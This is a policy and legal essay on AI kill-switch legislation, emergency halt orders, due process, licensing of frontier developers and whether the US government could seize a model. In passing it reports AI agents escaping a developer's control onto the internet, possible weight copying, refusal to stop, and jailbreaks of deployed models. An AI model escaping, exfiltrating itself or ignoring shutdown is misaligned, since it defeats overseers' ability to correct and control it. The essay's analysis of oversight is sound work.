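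Others worry that an attacker could use the switch. According to Reason, Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because it might have created a single point of failure. Slashdot similarly noted that criminals might target the remote controls proposed for AI chips in 2024. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the strongest claim, at least in its title.

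Chip controls could give attackers a new way to shut down AI systems, but the Kill Switch Act relies on access that a company's engineers already have. OpenAI can switch off its service today, so an attacker who took over the right accounts could too. The Act would add the risk that staff, under pressure to obey quickly, would act on a forged order. The government could reduce that risk by agreeing with companies on a secure way to verify orders.

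Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems. Plant operators accept some risk of a false alarm because an explosion would be much worse. A refinery's sensors can measure pressure and temperature against limits that engineers set in advance, but there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control over an AI system.

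That is part of Klaassen and Frazier's objection that kill-switch proposals are dangerously unclear. The federal bill names the homeland security secretary as the person who would decide. It is less complete on what officials could shut off, because the actions it lists do not include stopping a training run. It is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, as the Hugging Face example shows. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but people can reasonably support that requirement without wanting a politician to decide when to use the capability.

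### When can officials act before a hearing?

The Constitution bars federal and state governments from taking property, including a company's, without due process of law. Due process usually requires notice and a hearing first, but the Supreme Court has long made exceptions for emergencies. In 1908 it held that Chicago could destroy food its inspectors considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976, judges have decided what process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake, how much another procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure.

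The most useful precedent for AI is a 1977 law on coal mining. It requires federal inspectors to stop surface mining at once if it creates an imminent danger to the public. The operator can ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the power to stop mining before a hearing, noting that the law gave inspectors specific criteria and operators a prompt hearing afterwards.

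An order can become unlawful if the hearing comes too late. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled against it because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified. Anthropic was in a similar position in June, with far more money at stake.

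Officials could probably halt a dangerous model within hours if the danger was real and the law gave the developer a quick way to contest the order. The Kill Switch Act partly provides this. Its five-day deadline resembles the one in mining law, but the secretary who issued the order also reconsiders it, and can refuse by doing nothing. The D.C. Circuit is independent, but appeals courts do not normally hear witnesses, and a full appeal takes months. A company could ask for an emergency stay, but the judges would then have to decide a technical dispute largely on the secretary's account of the facts. A better law would guarantee a hearing before a trial judge or an independent panel within about a week.

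A company halted under export law has fewer protections. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but it cannot bring the ordinary claim that they ignored the evidence.

### The limits a good law would set

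A good trigger would depend on events that the developer and the government can both check, such as a model entering someone else's computers without permission, copying its weights to an outside server, or continuing to run after an instruction to stop. Misuse needs a different trigger, because the aim is to act before anyone gets hurt. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper about regulation in China, suggests that developers run prescribed tests for dangerous capabilities at set intervals. The results could give an early warning, but a high score shows only what a model could do, so officials should also need evidence that the model's safeguards have failed before they order a halt.

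Someone outside the department that issued the order should then check the finding. This check can come after the order because waiting for a laboratory report could defeat the purpose of an emergency power. Three days would often be long enough to reproduce a jailbreak or examine the logs of an escape. California plans to license independent verifiers who would give regulators their unredacted findings. But Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The panel therefore suggested that state officials could assign the auditors. Officials should certainly do so after an emergency order.

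Officials should give the developer written reasons with the order, even if only a page long. The Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to explain the decision to Congress, but it sets no deadline for doing so and does not require the secretary to give the developer reasons. Officials may need to keep some details secret, such as how a jailbreak works, but they can show these to a judge and to the engineers who have to fix the problem.

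Every order should also expire. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have argued for years that a president's emergency declarations should lapse unless Congress votes to extend them. Under current law, the president can renew a declaration every year, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end one over his veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution.

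States had the same dispute during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Michigan, one law required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days, while an older one had no time limit. When legislators refused an extension in 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on the older law, until the state Supreme Court struck it down that October. A president with both a kill-switch law and export controls would face the same temptation to use whichever had looser limits. In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters amended their constitution to end a governor's disaster declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

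Officials who want strong emergency powers should care about procedure too. In May 2020, Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order, mainly because the health department had not followed the rule-making process. The order ended immediately, in the middle of an outbreak. If a court threw out an AI halt order in the same way, a dangerous model could be back online before anyone had fixed it.

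A judge would be a better check on an AI halt order than a legislative vote. A halt order concerns one company and facts that a court can examine, whereas a pandemic order affects millions of people and raises policy questions. Federal courts already limit temporary restraining orders issued without notice to 14 days, with one extension for good cause. If the June order had expired after 14 days, the government would have had to justify it to a judge by June 26, the day Lutnick began to relax it.

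Courts also need the power to rule on orders that officials have already withdrawn. In November 2020 the Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on religious services, even though the state had just relaxed them for the groups that sued, because the governor could bring them back at any time. An AI company could use the same argument if an official lifted a halt order but reserved the right to reimpose it, as Lutnick did. Congress could remove any doubt by letting courts review an order for a fixed period after it ends.

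Finally, the order should state what the developer must do to restart. After a jailbreak, an independent tester should try close variations as well as the original prompts. After an escape, the tester could check that the developer has closed the route the agents used and that its monitors would catch another attempt. OpenAI's second escape in September shows that passing such a test does not guarantee safety, so service should often be restored in stages, starting with users who are unlikely to misuse the model. The test should cover only the failure that led to the order. If officials can demand proof that a model is safe in every respect before it restarts, they have in effect turned an emergency power into a licensing system.

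## Would licensing work better than emergency orders?

A government that issues an emergency order has to show that something has gone badly wrong. Under a licensing system, the developer's permission to train or release a model rests on conditions. After a failure, the regulator can suspend the licence because the developer broke a condition, without proving that a disaster is close. (The export licence that the Commerce Department demanded in June was different, because it concerned who could use the models and came with no safety standard.)

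Licensing would probably have handled most of the failures of 2026 better than an emergency order, but it would not remove the need for emergency powers. The Boeing 737 MAX and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island were both licensed, and officials still needed orders with immediate effect to stop them.

### Who has to prove what

A strict licence would divide the burden of proof roughly like this:

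| Stage | What happens | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer describes the model, its safeguards and its security | The developer, that its plan meets published standards |
| Testing | An agency or approved tester looks for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat the safeguards | The developer, that the remaining risk is acceptable; an unclear result counts against it |
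| Conditions | The regulator sets limits, such as who may use a version with fewer safeguards | The regulator, that each limit addresses a risk the law covers |
| Monitoring | The developer reports incidents, and inspectors check its records | The developer, that it is keeping to the conditions |
| Suspension | The regulator stops training, release or internal use | The regulator, that the developer broke a condition or that new evidence undermines the original approval |
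| Reinstatement | The developer repairs the fault and the tester checks the repair | The developer, that the repair works |

To suspend a licence, a regulator has to prove a breach, which is much easier than proving that a catastrophe is imminent. Suppose that in May 2026 OpenAI had held a licence requiring it to keep test agents off the internet and report any escape within three days. When its agents got out, the regulator could have suspended the hacking tests until the company closed their escape route, without having to argue that a few notes on an internal server amounted to a national emergency. This assumes that OpenAI would have reported the escape and that the licence covered tests inside the company.

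In the June dispute, a licence would have helped Anthropic as well as the government. Commerce would have had to say which standard the Amazon jailbreak breached, so Anthropic would have known what to fix. If government testers thought as highly of the safeguards as Anthropic says they did, there might have been no suspension.

A licence does not always allow quick action, however. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an American agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending the licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. So a regulator that wants to halt a model within hours still has to argue that the model is dangerous, though it would already have the developer's test results and security plans.

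### From the Senate framework to a testing bill

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate panel for an agency that could license powerful models and revoke those licences. That September the panel's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline proposing an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body could also audit applicants.

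Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is more detailed but weaker in one respect, because developers would not have to pass its tests before releasing a model. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile states. Developers would have to take part and hand over the information the department requests, and any that released a model without joining the programme would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, and could then decide whether to make passing the tests a condition of release.

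State legislatures have been wary of strict rules too. CSIS found that, up to June 2026, the most pro-regulatory state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. The finding predates the Hugging Face attack, so it may understate the support a licensing bill would get now.

### Amodei's proposals in June and November

On June 10, two days before Commerce ordered Anthropic's models offline, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei wanted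 this power limited to those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein observed that the Commerce letter sent that week was presumably not the kind of intervention Amodei meant.

Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws. Amodei writes in the essay that this was because the company had learned from its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can go wrong. The least important requirements may take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks may be missing from the list. A company can then rewrite its own policy, but it is much harder for Congress to rewrite a statute. By June he thought the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules.

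The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A new type of plane needs approval before an airline can put it into service, but the framework would not require an evaluator to approve each AI model before its release. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to hire an independent evaluator to review their six-monthly risk reports and publish any disagreements.

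The framework gives policymakers a list of options for blocking dangerous models. In the main one, an agency could act on four grounds:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place

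The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under the optional safeguards, the agency might have to sue before doing any of this, except for temporary measures in cases of imminent catastrophe. It might also be unable to act on its own view of the risk. That would guard against a repeat of June, when officials acted on a judgment they never published. But if a developer and its chosen evaluator both missed a danger that the agency had spotted, the agency would have to wait for one of them to agree before it could act.

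Other developers wanted less oversight. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, did not let the evaluator block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

On November 30 Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and rules to pace frontier development as a whole. Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The biggest change since June is that regulators could then stop the training or internal use, not just the release.

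A law that covers only releases would miss unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on federal oversight, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). A licence that used this definition would not cover a model while its developer used it only internally.

The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own experiment with this idea lasts 14 days, so Amodei is asking for a legal wait at least four times as long as the one his company has chosen. That need not be hypocritical, because a company that waits three months alone gives its rivals three months to gain on it, and it would lose much less ground if they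 had to wait too.

For the last principle, Amodei rejects a cap on computing power. He would instead block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. The essay suggests no values for them, so nobody can say whether the rule would have stopped any model so far.

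### The stronger alternative: a pause

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would go further than licensing by pausing advanced AI development instead of approving it model by model. Like the Kill Switch Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

One practical advantage of a pause is that officials do not need to judge whether a particular model is safe. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Its simplest option is a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including internal ones. More elaborate rules could follow once officials were able to administer them, which is a sensible order for a government with few experts.

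A pause treats careful and careless developers alike, so neither group gains anything by improving its safeguards. It also needs a rule for when it ends. If it ends when developers can show that their models are safe, Congress has to build much of a licensing system anyway.

Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is an objection to America pausing alone, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. The question is fair, because Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would apply even if China agreed to stop. The two positions may be closer in practice than they sound, since Amodei's plan would pause development if no developer could meet the safety standard at one of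 his thresholds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Faulty data from a single sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a repair, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

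China grounded the plane the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA said on March 12 that it had no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the plane on March 13, when satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the crashes. Although the plane needed FAA approval to fly, the FAA waited for evidence that it was unsafe, while regulators abroad wanted evidence that it was safe. Licensing therefore shifts the burden of proof to the company only if the regulator is willing to demand evidence of safety.

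The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of its certification work, and Boeing had not fully explained to the agency how powerful MCAS had become. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". AI regulators would face the same temptation to delegate, since the people who understand a model best usually work for its developer.

The restart went better. The FAA refused to promise Boeing a date and published its proposed requirements for public comment in August 2020. Boeing had to separate some wiring and rewrite the software so that it compared two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilots. Pilots also needed new simulator training. The FAA's administrator flew the plane himself before the agency cleared it on November 18, about 20 months after the grounding. European regulators did their own review and took two months longer.

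The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. It grounded 171 planes the next day and let them fly again about three weeks later, after each had passed a prescribed inspection. It also stopped Boeing from expanding production until the company improved its quality control. This is a good model for AI because the regulator cleared the inspected products but kept a restriction on the company whose methods had failed.

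Showing that a repair works is harder for AI than for aircraft. Investigators traced the 737 MAX crashes to software that engineers could read and rewrite. Nobody can read a neural network's weights that way, so retraining a model to stop one kind of behaviour may leave the cause in place or create a new problem. A tester can try thousands of attacks and still miss the one that works. AI failures can also be harder for outsiders to notice than a plane crash. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for weeks before any outsider knew.

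### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The other, Unit 1, was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Unit 1 to stay shut until the owner had made changes and a board had held hearings. It did not restart until October 3, 1985.

Regulators had reason to be cautious because the two reactors had the same owner and similar designs, and the accident had exposed bad training and confusing controls. But the commission had also temporarily shut other reactors from the same manufacturer that spring, and those were running again within months. Unit 1 took six and a half years, mainly because the list of issues kept growing. In August 1979 the commission gave the owner a list of required improvements. In 1981 some operators were found to have cheated on their licensing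 exams, and engineers found corrosion in the plant's steam generators. In 1984 the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests at the damaged reactor. A dispute over whether the commission had to consider residents' psychological distress went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1983 that it did not.

Some of this is justified. A regulator should care whether the people running a reactor cheat in exams, even if exams were not an issue when the shutdown began. But a company cannot plan a repair if the regulator can keep adding faults to the list. A better rule would let the regulator add a restart condition only for new evidence of danger, with a deadline for deciding each one.

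The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unable to do its job properly with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. The agency then put resident inspectors at every plant. They are a good precedent for the embedded evaluators Amodei wants, except that the inspectors work for the government. In 2026, AI companies chose which outside evaluators to admit, and thezvi reports that those evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access they were promised.

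Reactors are a poor guide to how long an AI shutdown should last. Unit 1 ran for another 34 years after it restarted, so it was still valuable to its owner after the wait. But Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 after five months. A suspension as long as the 737 MAX's would effectively be permanent for the model, and the developer would be better off starting again. Developers therefore have a very strong reason to avoid suspension, but a regulator that is slow to accept that a repair works can destroy a product without deciding to ban it.

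### Would a licence protect the largest developers?

When Amodei made his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The economic argument is sound, because testing, security and lawyers cost much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a small rival pays more per customer. Anthropic can also help write standards that its own models already meet.

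Anthropic replies that its framework exempts small companies. No duty would apply to a start-up until it passed the revenue or spending threshold, and by then it could afford to comply. Some of the other terms are also bad for large companies. Amodei would let states go further than Congress and would still allow lawsuits against companies that follow the rules. A speed limit would mostly slow the leading company, so a leader that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to ask for one.

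But a threshold that protects competition also leaves a gap in safety. A small company might train a dangerous model cheaply, especially by copying a larger model's answers, and Anthropic's rules would not apply to it. The framework accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as training gets cheaper. Some small companies would then need a licence, and the objection that licensing harms competition would apply again. Public money for testing would help, since a start-up could then get a licence without paying for an evaluation designed for a company with Anthropic's budget.

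David Sacks has mocked the plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, responds that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. An essay in Common Dreams, which wants Congress to require a federal licence before any frontier developer sells shares to the public, makes a similar claim about drugs, aviation and nuclear power. The claim is convincing for drugs and aviation but less so for nuclear power, where American utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. Weak demand and high interest rates were major causes, but changing safety rules added to the delays and costs. Aviation is safe and profitable, but Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. High development costs would probably have limited competition anyway,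 but there is little reason to expect licensing to produce a market with many companies.

### Open-weight developers

Licensing suits hosted models much better than open-weight ones. Once a developer has published the weights, the regulator can do very little to monitor the model or suspend its use. It must decide before release whether to allow publication, and it cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

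A cautious official would demand more proof of safety from open-weight developers, including tests with the safeguards removed, since users can remove them. Meeting this standard would be expensive for developers who release their models for free, and the researchers and small companies that rely on those models would lose out. The best solution is to require licences only for models that testers find capable of very serious harm. Most open-weight models are well behind the frontier and wouldn't need one. A stricter test would be justified for the few that did, because developers can't take back a model's weights after releasing them.

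### Slowness

Emergency orders exist because ordinary regulation is slow, and licensing may also be too slow for AI. In his June essay, Amodei offers drug regulation as one model for AI but complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. A frontier developer could release a dozen models in that time.

Clinical trials take up most of those years because researchers have to wait for human bodies to respond. Tests on an AI model can take days, and many can run at once. Congress could also set a deadline for each decision, but it would have to decide what happens if the agency missed it. Automatic approval would reward developers for submitting more paperwork than officials could read, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed agency stop the industry by accident. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer release the model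 to a limited group of users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, until the agency decides.

Speed also depends on testers who are good enough to trust, and there are few. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology says that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work has yet to be built, much of it by policymakers. Even if Congress passed a licensing law tomorrow, the government would still need an emergency power for the years it took to hire people and write standards.

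### Capture and political pressure

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, claims that the organisations able to evaluate AI are so closely tied to Anthropic's funders and founders that the company would in effect supervise its competitors. The article overstates this, and the proposals would let government agencies do the testing themselves. But AI safety is a small field, and people often move between companies, charities and testing groups, so conflicts of interest are a real danger.

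Anthropic's framework has some good proposals for keeping evaluators independent. Evaluators would disclose their funding and shareholdings, a common industry fund could pay them, and an agency could assign the best ones to developers at random. California also plans to license its verifiers. But a developer could still write documents to satisfy the law and make its real decisions separately. Thezvi says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another for its own use, and doubts that anyone could design a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. Inspectors who can run their own tests protect against this better than longer reports do.

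Politicians could also abuse licensing. An emergency order ends, but a licensed developer would keep needing the government's permission for each new model. A president who disliked a company's politics, or wanted fewer limits on military use of its models, could leave its next application unanswered. Common Dreams warns that licences must not be used to extract such favours.

Libertarian critics see this danger in any government control of AI. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that political decisions would replace the competition that shows which ideas work. The article is mainly about state ownership and accepts generally applicable regulation as an alternative. Its author, Adam Thierer, also objected to the June shutdown, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc'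 AI regulation* (2026). People who distrust regulators have good reason to dislike improvised orders even more. An agency would find it harder to extract promises like those Commerce got from Anthropic in June if it had to apply the same tests to every developer, give reasons for a refusal and defend them quickly in court.

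## Can a government or its military lawfully take over a model or its developer?

An emergency order or a suspended licence leaves the model with its developer. The US government can make a developer sell it a model, and it can buy shares in the company, but no current statute lets the president or the military take over a model because it is dangerous. Congress could pass such a statute, though the government would usually have to pay the owners.

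People use "seizure" for at least five different acts, each with its own legal basis.

| Act | Strongest American authority | Main limit | Does it fit a safety failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel the developer to supply the government | Defense Production Act | The developer keeps the model | Only to get help with repairs |
| Take a copy of the weights | A search warrant | The copy is evidence for a criminal case | Only if someone may have committed a crime |
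| Take operating control | A Cold War law on military supplies | It covers goods made exclusively for the armed forces | No |
| Buy shares | A deal with the company, or the stock market | A small stake gives no control | No |
| Nationalise the developer | A new act of Congress | Compensation, and the time it takes to pass a law | Yes, if Congress writes it that way |

### Compelling a developer to supply the government

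Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that factories would fill Korean War orders first. The Act's priority power lets the government send a company a "rated" order, which the company must accept and fill ahead of its other work. The government still pays, and customers who have to wait cannot sue the company for obeying. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. The Act's allocation power also lets the president decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities.

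The powers in the Defense Production Act are meant to get things made and delivered. As the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains, Congress has repeatedly broadened the Act's definition of national defence, which now includes protecting critical infrastructure. After an AI attack on hospitals, officials could probably use a priority order to make a developer's engineers help with the repairs. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that the law has become a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. But even a generous reading would not easily cover an order to stop supplying a model altogether.

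The allocation power comes closer, because the president might use it to direct a data centre to reserve its chips for government work, leaving none to run the dangerous model. But before he controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Chips might meet that test, but a model would not be scarce, because its developer can copy it for almost nothing. H.R. 7688, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would also limit such control to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president tells Congress that he needs longer.

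Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). H.R. 7688 would extend them for five years. On October 22 the Trump administration said it would use the Act to put $150 million into fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. It relied on section 303, which covers purchases and finance. That section was among the powers due to expire, so Congress had presumably extended the Act by then, perhaps only for a few weeks. Expiry would matter in an emergency. When the Act lapsed in late 2025, agencies could not issue new rated contracts until Congress renewed it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

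The regulations also let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or orders something the company does not supply. Anthropic might have needed those exceptions in early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

This dispute was about terms of use, and no model had failed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and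 that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from anyone who worked with the department, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the Act treats it as essential.

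It isn't clear that the Act would have worked. Anthropic could have argued that the Pentagon was rejecting its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same product, since the restrictions on its version of Claude existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used the model. No court has settled the question, because Hegseth carried out his other threat instead.

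After Amodei refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. It also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

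Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on March 9. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misused the procurement law. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into the model after deployment.

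The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority held the company's motives did not matter and that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly and honestly enforces limits on its product is not the sort of danger the law was written for, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

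Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product. This is a reasonable concern for the Pentagon as a buyer, and a reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin said the department was free to do. It does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

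On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other agencies may still use it, and Judge Lin's ruling against the parallel designation remains in force.

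A designation lets the Pentagon stop buying a model but not seize it. It would also be poorly suited to a real loss of control, because the statute the D.C. Circuit applied covers the risk that a person will sabotage or manipulate a product, and a model that misbehaves by itself may not qualify.

In October, the Pentagon's Emil Michael threatened uncooperative developers with export controls and said the government also had other tools, such as enforcement by the Justice Department. He cited the June order against Fable and Mythos, saying that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull a jailbroken model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

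Export controls cannot transfer a model to the government, but a developer that fears losing its foreign customers might voluntarily hand over a great deal. Courts can limit such pressure when officials aim it at speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a regulator may not use threats to make companies punish someone for their views. A developer would have a much weaker case if officials threatened it over a real hazard.

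### Copying the weights

Investigators can get a search warrant to copy computer files, including model weights, if a judge finds probable cause to think the files are evidence of a crime. They might not be able to get one after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, because federal computer-crime law mainly punishes people who break into systems knowingly or intentionally, and a developer whose agents escaped by accident may not have done so. A warrant would let the government study the model as evidence but not use it for military purposes.

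The Defense Production Act lets the president demand records and inspect property to carry out the Act. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that relied on the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could try requiring such reports again after a safety failure, which is one of the better uses of the Act. However, the Act would be a doubtful basis for demanding a full working copy of the weights. Even if a court allowed that demand, it would not stop the developer from running its own copy.

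### Taking operating control

Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has any interest. Large American developers have foreign investors, so this power can reach them. But a freeze leaves the property with its owner and does not entitle an official to run the company.

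The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners who took part. The government could therefore use it if an enemy state stole a model and ran it on rented servers in Virginia, but not if an American company's own AI agents escaped its control. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so the justices would be unlikely to find in it an implied power to take over companies.

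Without a statute, the president would have to rely on the Constitution, as Harry Truman did in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, so Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers, but under government orders. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure.

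Judges today usually start with Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He sorted presidential acts into three categories:

- When Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president has only his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend on events.
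- When the act conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its weakest, and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

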